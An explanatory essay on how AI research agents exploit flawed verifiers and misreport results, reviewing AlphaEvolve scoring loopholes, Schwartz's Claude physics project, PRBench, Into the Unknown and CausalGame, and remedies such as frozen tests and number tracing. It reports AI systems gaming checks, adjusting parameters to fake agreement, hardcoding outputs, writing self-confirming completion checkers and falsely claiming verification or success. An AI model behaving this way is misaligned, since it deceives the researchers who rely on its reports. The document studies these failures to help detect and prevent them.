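Searches exploit flawed scoring in pure mathematics too, where a theorem sometimes shows that a score is impossible. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied the program-search system AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions.

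The first problem they tried asks for a function $f$ that overlaps as much as possible with every shifted copy of itself, for shifts $t$ from 0 to 1. For functions that are never negative, the score is

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le1}\int f(x)f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}.$$

Mathematicians have proved that the quantity AlphaEvolve was trying to maximize can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that scored above that limit because of errors in the numerical integration.

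Numerical integration is easy to exploit in this way because it samples a function only at separate points. Suppose a function has a spike a thousandth as wide as the gap between sample points. If a sample point lands on the spike, a simple routine counts it as filling the whole gap and makes its area 1,000 times too large; otherwise the routine misses the spike completely.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integral of a step function is an exact sum, so spikes can't cause numerical integration errors. The overlap also varies linearly with the shift between consecutive multiples of the step width, so a program can find the exact minimum by checking those multiples and the two ends of the range.

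The other example is the problem of finding the smallest share of all possible triangles that a very large network can contain, given its share of all possible links. A network with half of all possible links can have almost no triangles, but one with two thirds of them must have at least two ninths of all possible triangles.

AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The scoring program joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and smaller areas scored better. But parts of the true boundary bulge upward between points, so a straight line can pass below it. For example, a line joining the two cases above gives a triangle share of 0.111 when the network has 7/12 of all links, but the true minimum there is about 0.119.

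AlphaEvolve chose points whose connecting lines cut off as much of the curve as possible. The researchers noticed the mistake because the total area came out smaller than the known optimum. Each point came from a valid network, but the straight lines between the points gave wrong values for networks that nobody had checked.

The repair uses the fact that the boundary, the minimum share of triangles, never falls as the share of links grows and rises at most three times as fast. The new scoring program drew a horizontal line to the left of every point and a line with slope 3 to the right. The true boundary can't lie above any of these lines. In the example, they give an estimate of 0.222 at 7/12 of all links, which is much too high but can't lead the search to report an impossible result. More points bring the estimate closer to the true boundary, and with this score AlphaEvolve converged to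 the correct curve.

### Checking between the grid points

Engineers often need a condition to hold everywhere, such as a thickness that is never negative. A simple verifier tests it on a grid of points a distance $h$ apart. Georgiev and colleagues name this treatment of positivity as one source of the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited. The function

$$f(x)=-\sin^2(\pi x/h)$$

shows why it fails. At every grid point, $x$ is a whole number times $h$, so the sine is zero and $f$ passes the test. Between the grid points $f$ is negative, reaching $-1$ halfway. A finer grid would expose this particular function, but a search could then find another that fits the finer grid.

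The verifier can close the gap if it knows that the slope of $f$ never exceeds some number $L$ in size. Every $x$ lies within $h/2$ of a grid point $g$, so

$$f(x)\ge f(g)-\frac{Lh}{2}.$$

If the verifier requires every grid value to be at least $Lh/2$, then $f$ can't be negative anywhere. With $L=2$ and $h=0.01$, for example, the grid values must be at least 0.01. The function $-\sin^2(\pi x/h)$ has a maximum slope of $\pi/h$, so its grid values would have to be at least $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. Its grid values are all zero, so the verifier rejects it.

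$L$ has to come from a proof or from a restriction on the allowed functions. If the verifier estimated the slope from the grid values, it would get zero for $-\sin^2(\pi x/h)$ and accept it. The stricter test also wrongly rejects some functions. For example, $x^2$ is never negative, but it fails however fine the grid is because it touches zero at $x=0$.

Interval arithmetic is another way to check every point. It calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, adding the interval $[a,b]$ to $[c,d]$ gives $[a+c,b+d]$. The computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the true answer. If the interval computed for $f$ over some stretch lies entirely above zero, $f$ is positive at every point of that stretch.

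The function $f(x)=x^2-x+0.3$ has a minimum of 0.05 for $x$ between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds each term separately finds that $x^2$ lies in $[0,1]$ and $-x$ lies in $[-1,0]$, so $f$ lies in $[-0.7,1.3]$. This range is correct but too wide to show that $f$ is positive, because the calculation treats $x^2$ and $-x$ as if they could vary independently. If the verifier splits the interval into 25 equal pieces and repeats the calculation on each, every lower bound is above 0.01, which proves that $f$ is positive throughout. Applying the same method to a function's derivative gives a reliable value for $L$.

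Rigorous checks are slower, so it makes sense to run a quick check during the search and a strict one on the best results. Georgiev and colleagues' work on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem shows how much a strict check can lower a result. The aim is to find the largest rigid object that can get through a corridor with two turns in different planes. AlphaEvolve found a shape with an estimated volume of 1.84. The researchers proved that the volume is at least 1.81 by counting only the small cells that stayed inside the corridor for the entire journey. This is still above the 1.77 they estimated for the better of two earlier candidates.

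Verifiers for discrete problems can also have loopholes. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find methods for rebuilding a network from copies that each have one point missing. Early versions of the verifier compared networks by a short code computed from their structure, but different networks can have the same code. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are a standard example, because every point in both has exactly two neighbours.

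A search could therefore learn to match the code without rebuilding the network. Bérczi switched to exact comparisons, randomly relabelled the points of each test network five times, and counted only the worst result. For planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing lines, AlphaEvolve found a method that rebuilt all 896 test cases, so the method probably did not rely on matching codes.

### Physics the simulator leaves out

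Interval arithmetic is hard to apply to a large engineering simulation because the ranges tend to widen at every step until they are too wide to be of much use. A more practical check is to run the design through a second solver that works differently. *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation* (2026) describes an agent that does this for couplers, which split light between two channels on a chip. One solver supplies the numbers for the design, and an independent solver then tests it. The language model proposes the gap between the channels and judges when the search has converged, but it can't supply a simulation result.

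The same approach gives some support to the stent design in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026). A stent is a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. A language model adjusted about 1,650 values in the design, and the quantity it had to minimise fell by a third within 15 simulations. The gain held in an independent, more detailed model of the stent's full deployment. A person still had to write the simulation set-up, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

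Two solvers can still agree on a wrong answer if their equations leave out the same effect. This is called model-form error, and the small-angle pendulum equation is one source of it. Interval arithmetic doesn't reduce this error, because it can prove only what the equations imply.

The solar-panel simulator leaves out losses that occur when connected cells receive different amounts of light. Suppose two cells each produce 0.5 volts, but one can supply 1 amp and the other, half in shadow, only 0.5 amps. Their separate outputs add up to 0.75 watts. When connected in series, both cells must carry the same current, so together they produce only about 0.5 watts.

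This loss could change which design is best. A flat panel doesn't shade itself, but many of the three-dimensional designs have cells in partial shadow for much of the day. The simulator also leaves out diffuse light from the sky, and the score covers a single day in June. The Tilted Waffle's partitions tilt 19 degrees to the south to suit the noon sun on that date, but in December, Boston's noon sun is about 66 degrees from overhead. Brenner and colleagues chose one day for illustration and didn't build any of the designs, so their results are best read as ideas for further testing.

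A search tends to make model-form error worse. If the simulator leaves out an effect that would make some designs perform worse, those designs look better than they are, and the search keeps them. The floating panels are an extreme example, because the simulator left out gravity.

A design must also be possible to assemble. *PCEval* (2026), a benchmark for electronic circuits, therefore requires a buildable physical layout as well as a successful simulation. A layout fails if it contains pin conflicts or bypasses the breadboard (the plastic board that holds the parts), since nobody could build it as described.

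### What happened when people built the designs

Very few studies have built designs that a language model proposed and that passed a simulator's checks. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) reports one small test with continuum robots, which bend along their length like a tentacle. The researchers chose three designs that had done well in simulation, printed and assembled them, and tried them on the same tasks. All three, including a gripper with six fingers that curl into a helix, worked well enough to perform real tasks. The test doesn't give a success rate, because the researchers built only three designs and chose them for their simulated performance. They also report that they couldn't directly build a number of other designs that had done well in simulation, because the simulation made idealised assumptions.

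Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) give much better evidence in *RoboBuilder*, because they built every design that passed a task in simulation. They asked four leading AI agents to design small robots from 132 types of toy-brick-style parts, motors and, on some tasks, a custom 3D-printed part. Each agent also wrote the program that ran the motors. The robots had to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap, a rope and a seesaw, each at three levels of difficulty.

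The team first used a simulator based on public data about the parts. Fifteen robots passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres gripped less than they did in the simulator, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears slipped out of contact.

Claude Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator. It asked the researchers for simple bench tests, which showed, for example, that a friction pin could resist a twist of only 4.5 newton-millimetres, where the simulator had assumed 24.5. It also compared videos of the real robots with their simulations and added missing effects, including joints that peel apart under load and a power supply that weakens when the motors work hard. It kept a change only if the change made the simulator reproduce the outcomes of one set of filmed runs and the result also held on a separate set.

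| Designs tested | Simulated passes that worked in reality |
|---|---|
| Initial designs, public part data | 0 of 15 |
| Improved simulator, all three levels | 66% |
| Improved simulator, two easier levels | 73% |
| Two easier levels, after one round of redesign | 93% |

Fifteen failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, so chance can't explain the rise to 66%. But the robots had also changed, so the comparison isn't purely between two simulators. All these rates somewhat overstate reliability, because a robot got up to three attempts and needed to succeed only once.

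The improved simulator had correctly predicted 35 of the 38 filmed runs (92%), including 9 of the 10 in the separate set. It did worse on the new designs, where about a third of its passes were false acceptances. One likely reason is that the agents kept revising their robots until the simulator accepted them, which favours robots whose performance it overestimates. A simulator can therefore be less accurate on designs that a search selects than on ordinary designs.

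The final improvement, from 73% to 93%, came from a cycle like the one in the solar-panel study, but it used real failures instead of inspection. An agent received videos of its robot failing and identified where the real run differed from the simulation. It could then make a small change to its own copy of the simulator, but the system accepted the change only if the original robot now failed in simulation the same way it had in the video. The new design had to pass in the corrected simulator and in at least three of five runs with slightly different motor speeds, strengths and timing.

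A robot with spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction between the plastic and the bumps, and the simulated robot then got stuck in the same way. Opus 5.5 next designed a robot with slower, stronger gearing and wheels shaped like legs, which crossed the real bumps.

This kind of check is slow. Nehme and colleagues estimate that building, repairing and testing 135 robots took 240 hours, or almost two hours per robot. In the main benchmark they built only designs that had passed in simulation, so nobody knows how many of the rejected designs would have worked.

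## What happens when the model runs its own checks?

When a language model writes a test, runs it and reports the result, a pass can be very weak evidence that the answer is correct. In studies published in 2026, models adjusted calculations until they matched a simulation, drew curves without using the simulation's output, and reported numbers that belonged to other experiments. Stronger models do these things less often, but they still describe work they did not do.

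When a model writes the test for its own answer, the test tends to leave out whatever the model overlooked. If the model runs the test, it can change the inputs or the pass mark after a failure. If it reports the result, a reader can't tell a computed number from an invented one without opening the files.

Suppose a formula is missing a factor of 2, so it predicts 0.50 where a simulation gives 1.00. An external verifier would reject the formula, but a model that controls the comparison can multiply the prediction by a "normalization" factor of 2, and the plot will look the same as if the formula were right.

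A pass is weaker evidence if the model can keep adjusting until it gets one. Suppose a formula has an even chance of being right, and right formulas always pass. If 5% of wrong formulas pass, a formula that passes has a $1/(1+0.05)$, or about 95%, chance of being right. If the model keeps adjusting until 90% of wrong formulas pass, that chance is only $1/(1+0.9)$, or about 53%.

### A particle-physics paper in two weeks

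Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, saw all three weaknesses while supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a research project. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account in March 2026.

The project was about collisions between electrons and positrons, which produce a spray of particles. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray, and theory predicts how often each value should occur. At one value the distribution has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the standard approximation breaks down. The task was to correct the prediction there by resummation, which adds up the terms that cause the breakdown from every order of the approximation.

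Schwartz chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, and was confident of solving it without AI. The model did all the calculations, programming and writing. Schwartz could give it only text instructions and work from GPT and Gemini, and could not edit files or paste in his or her own calculations. The three models together produced a plan with 102 tasks.

The external check was EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates these collisions. Claude compiled it, generated events and compared them with its formulas. At first it had trouble with factors of 2 and with sorting the events into bins. After a few tries, the theory and the simulation agreed very well. By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations and plots.

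Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. When Schwartz questioned a term containing $\ln 3$, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It is unclear from the account whether Claude had also done this with the early EVENT2 plot. EVENT2 was a separate program, but Claude controlled the comparison with it, including the normalization, the bins and the formulas.

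A later plot had a convincing but incorrect uncertainty band. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined uncertainties from three parts of the calculation: the initial high-energy collision ("hard"), the narrow sprays of particles ("jet") and the low-energy radiation ("soft"). Claude decided the hard variations were too large and left them out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar, so the error was not apparent from the plot's appearance.

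Schwartz also asked Claude to confirm that its formulas expanded correctly into the ordinary theory. Claude wrote documents in which it claimed to have done so, but they contained coefficients that were not in the paper. In one document, it argued that the coefficients satisfied a consistency condition because they had been constructed to satisfy it, which assumes what the check was meant to test.

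The most serious mistake was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into hard, jet and soft functions. Claude had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't notice the mistake at first. Every later calculation depended on the formula, so comparing those calculations with one another could not reliably expose the error. It took Schwartz hours to confirm the problem. Claude then corrected it after one instruction to derive a new jet function from first principles.

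### The cross-checks that found errors

Claude couldn't identify which checks to make, so Schwartz named several that are standard in the field. Each one exposed mistakes in the equations or the code.

One was renormalization group invariance. The formula contains an arbitrary energy scale, $\mu$, which physicists introduce to separate the parts of the calculation. The hard, jet and soft functions all depend on $\mu$, but the physical prediction can't. In simplified form, their rates of change must therefore cancel:

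$$\gamma_H+\gamma_J+\gamma_S=0,$$

where each $\gamma$ is the rate at which the logarithm of one function changes with $\ln\mu$. A wrong jet function will often break this balance. However, a formula copied whole from another system could still balance, because it was consistent in that system.

Another was the fixed-order limit, in which one expands the new formula and compares it term by term with the ordinary theory. For example, a resummed factor might have the form

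$$e^{-aL^2}=1-aL^2+\frac{a^2L^4}{2}-\dots,$$

where $a$ is proportional to the strength of the force and $L$ is a large logarithm. If the model wrote $e^{-aL^2/2}$ by mistake, the first correction would be $-aL^2/2$, half the size the ordinary theory requires. The coefficients have to come from an independent calculation. If the model invents them, as Claude did, the check is worthless.

Redoing a calculation from scratch also helped. In the draft, soft radiation changed the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy, but a new derivation showed that the change depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane of the collision. Claude could usually carry out a standard check in about five minutes once Schwartz named it. But it lacked the judgment to choose the checks itself, and it often wrote "verified" when it hadn't checked anything.

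Schwartz also asked GPT and Gemini to check Claude's detailed calculations. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but in a few cases they all missed the same terms. None seemed able to apply MS-bar subtraction correctly. This standard convention removes infinities from a calculation, along with certain accompanying constants. One of these constants is $\ln(4\pi)$, and the models couldn't work out what to do when it was left over.

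Shared gaps like this one greatly reduce the value of extra reviewers. If three reviewers each independently miss an error 30% of the time, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. If they miss it because of the same gap in their knowledge, all three will still miss it 30% of the time.

The paper came out in January 2026. The work took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that it would have taken three to five months without AI. The method was very useful to someone who could judge the answer. The account covers a single project with a 2025 model, so one can't calculate an error rate from it, but it shows how a draft can look finished before anyone has properly checked it.

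### Files that look complete

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap across 30 tasks in 11 areas of physics. For each task, agents received a published paper and had to write its algorithms from scratch and reproduce its numerical results. They attempted each task three times, and a grading model compared their work with the results of specialists who had already reproduced the paper.

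The best agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex.

| What the grader assessed | Weight in the total | Best agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the method | 5% | 78% |
| Correctness of the code | 30% | 43% |
| Accuracy of the data | 60% | 21% |
| Completeness of the files | 5% | 92% |
| Overall | 100% | 34% |

With equal weights, the same agent would have scored 58.5%. The benchmark's weights are more sensible, because a complete set of files is little use if the numbers in them are wrong. An attempt counted as a complete reproduction only if it scored above 90% in all four categories, and no agent achieved this on any task.

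In one task, an agent had to simulate chains of quantum particles with a method called the density matrix renormalization group. The method builds up the chain in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the result. The agent's program appeared to contain every stage, but the "sweeps" only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures drew exponential curves from decay constants the agent had typed into the code, instead of using the simulation's output. The results in several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

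The instructions had explicitly forbidden hardcoded output. Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern in several tasks, usually after the real program had crashed, failed to converge or run too slowly. They suggest that agents lose track of their original instructions during long tasks.

Many other failures involved no invented data. In one program, a missing factor of $i$ (the square root of −1) turned an entire array of results into "not a number". In another, a missing step in a Fourier transform shifted a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, which left almost nothing in the time window of interest. The agents almost never traced a strange result back to its cause, and they rarely tested their programs on cases with known answers.

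### Do newer models check themselves better?

Newer models do better, but most still fail a strict test. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems, mostly in physics, chemistry, materials and quantum computing. Each agent had to run the experiments and write a paper, and could read the required conditions in advance. These problems have no reference answers, so the results aren't directly comparable with PRBench's.

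A grading model, GPT-6-Astra, assessed each submission four times. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether the paper honestly describes the work. None met all the scientific conditions.

| Agent's model | Submissions that passed the integrity check |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 |
| Six other models | 0 of 90 |

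A submission failed if it missed any criterion. Astra met 98% of the individual criteria, but it also graded its own work. As a check, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude passed 12 of these, while Astra had passed 6, but both graders found the fewest integrity failures among OpenAI's agents. Astra's high ranking therefore probably doesn't come only from favoring its own work, though pass rates depend on the grader.

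The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and the code, found in 90 submissions. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not completed. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Only two submissions presented hardcoded results as computed ones.

Lee and colleagues also read the working records of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a limited check as proof of a broader claim, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. Fable then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from this program. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never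 started.

Further self-review didn't reveal the omission, because Fable kept relying on its checker. The benchmark restarted agents up to five times so they could review their own work. It stopped restarting them once they judged the work complete, but the grader found only one of the 135 submissions complete.

In 34 of the 64 records, agents recognised that they had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or went ahead anyway, which is a different problem from a false report. GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, acknowledged that its method had missed its targets and wrote the paper around those results, so a reader would know that the work was unsuccessful.

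### Claimed and simulated success

Sometimes an agent declares success before it has any evidence. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which an agent designs a drone by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven parts. The agent can test designs on up to 200 drones in up to ten batches. A simulator then flies 1,000 drones with the final design and measures how many survive.

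The game is hard because the obvious conclusions can be wrong. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna makes a drone easier for the enemy to detect, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to survive. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes the problem worse.

In 39 sessions, an agent declared success although its design was clearly below the required survival rate. GLM-4.7 announced that the mission was complete and predicted more than 75% survival, but only 50.1% of the drones survived. GPT-OSS-120B described its drones as "comfortably above" the same threshold, but only 49.5% survived. With 1,000 drones, chance can't explain differences this large.

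The experiment's design implies about 2,500 sessions, so agents falsely claimed success in roughly 1.5% of them. The rate must be higher among unsuccessful sessions, because agents can only make a false claim of success when their design fails.

An agent's own small trials can easily make it overconfident. Suppose a design has a true survival rate of 65%, and the agent tests it in ten batches of 20 drones. Each batch has about a 25% chance of reaching 75% survival, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one will. If the agent reports its best batch, it will probably claim a success that the final test won't reproduce.

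### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A number in an AI-written paper can be wrong even though it appears in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions. They excluded settings and other numbers that weren't results, which left 211 claims. They traced 158 of these to the right result, and the other 53 were unsupported.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate this share at 81%. In one paper, the error reported for a new method was a standard deviation from a different experiment. In another, a score of 0.9992 belonged to the baseline method, not the new one.

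Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents usually misattribute real results rather than invent results. The examples above support this, but the 81% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also tested deliberately wrong values, made by slightly changing numbers from the papers, and 88% of those matched something in the files too, so an invented number would probably have a match. In one case, a quantum circuit's overhead of 1.57 matched a log entry for a time of 1.57 seconds.

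To trace numbers more reliably, the researchers built a checker that doesn't use a language model.

1. It extracts each decimal, percentage or number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the surrounding words or table labels.
2. It searches the result files for values that round to that number.
3. It scores how well the words around the number match the label of each value it finds.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different decoys. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
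5. It certifies the number only if the score is high enough and the real value scores better than every decoy.

The table compares it with two alternatives on the 211 labelled claims. In the third method, Claude Opus 5.5 received the same evidence as the human labellers.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
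| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. It certified 49% of the traceable numbers in the sample (its recall), or about 35% after adjusting for the extra certified claims in the sample. On papers the researchers had set aside for a final test, precision was 93% and adjusted recall was 34%.

Because recall is low, an uncertified number is often correct. In the final test, more than half of the uncertified numbers were traceable, so treating them all as false would wrongly reject many of them. Combining the checker with Claude worked well for certification. Among claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

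### Fixing the test and separating the run

Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) propose several remedies in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* and build them into a research system called PhysKit. They have used it in six projects but haven't yet measured how much it reduces errors. The failures above give some idea of what each remedy would catch.

In a long PhysKit project, the user approves the goal and the scoring program before the search starts, and the agent can't change them afterwards. A similar rule would have helped with Schwartz's uncertainty band. If separate software had required all three kinds of variation, Claude could not have left one out for looking too large. AutoMOOSE's Skeptic also applies fixed physical tests.

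A frozen test can still be wrong. Fable's completion checker would have kept reporting 41 of 41 if someone had frozen it. PhysKit therefore first tries the scoring program on cases with known results. For Fable's checker, a suitable case would be a set of results missing a planned run that the checker's list also omitted. A person would be more likely to choose such a case if they worked from the original plan.

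Keeping the test fixed also doesn't prevent overfitting. In one PhysKit project, an agent improved a neural network that reconstructs electric currents from magnetic images. It first reproduced the published results, then reduced the error by about 33% over 38 experiments. It repeated promising experiments with different random starting values, which guards against a lucky training run. But it used the same simulated test set throughout to choose the best network, so some of the improvement could be specific to that set.

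Running the code separately prevents the agent from altering the result, but it doesn't guarantee that the code does what the agent says it does. If a separate computer ran the scripts from the quantum-chain task, it would draw the same invented curves. A verifier could expose them by changing an input, such as the chain's length or the strength of an interaction, and checking whether the curves change as they should in a real simulation. Curves drawn from typed-in constants would stay the same.

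Separate execution also fails if the agent can find hidden information about the test. In early CausalGame runs, the simulator's interface revealed the name of the hidden scenario. Agents repeated the name in 20% to 62% of their reports, depending on the model, and the leak raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points in the affected runs. Chen and colleagues then fixed the leak. PHACT separates proposing from certifying, and it also needs control over what passes between the model and the engine.

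### Blind reviewers and different models

PhysKit recommends using reviewers that haven't seen the proposer's reasoning, preferably ones built on different models. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested both ideas on 30 pieces of software-related work, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material, so it served as the same-model reviewer.

Reviewers in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which was not significantly different from the 27.1% scored by reviewers in the original session. Hiding the earlier conversation from reviewers may matter more when it contains a verdict, since a false verdict misled the judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested.

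One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude in new sessions. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

These results concern software, so they are only a rough guide to physics. But they fit Schwartz's experience, in which other models caught many mistakes but sometimes shared Claude's gaps. A different kind of check, such as a numerical integral or a known limit, is more likely than another language model to expose a shared gap.

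Song left one set of reviews out of the study because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these descriptions were the model's actual findings.

### Tracing each number to code

PhysKit stores each experiment with the code, settings and input data that produced it. Before a report reaches the user, it recalculates important values from the stored results instead of copying them from the text. This should catch many of the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, if it also checks that each value has the right label.

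A checker has to trace a paper's numbers past the result file to the script that produced them. In the quantum-chain task, the agent had saved its invented curves as ordinary data files, so a checker that only compared a paper with those files could certify the numbers. Tracing them to the script would reveal that they came from typed-in constants and not from the simulation.

Of 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released random seeds or execution records. Without these, a reader may be able to rerun the program but not establish which run produced a particular number.

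Tracing would not have exposed the wrong factorization formula in Schwartz's project, because Claude could have calculated every number from that formula correctly and kept a complete record of the code. Finding the mistake required either a physicist questioning the formula or a comparison with results that didn't depend on it.
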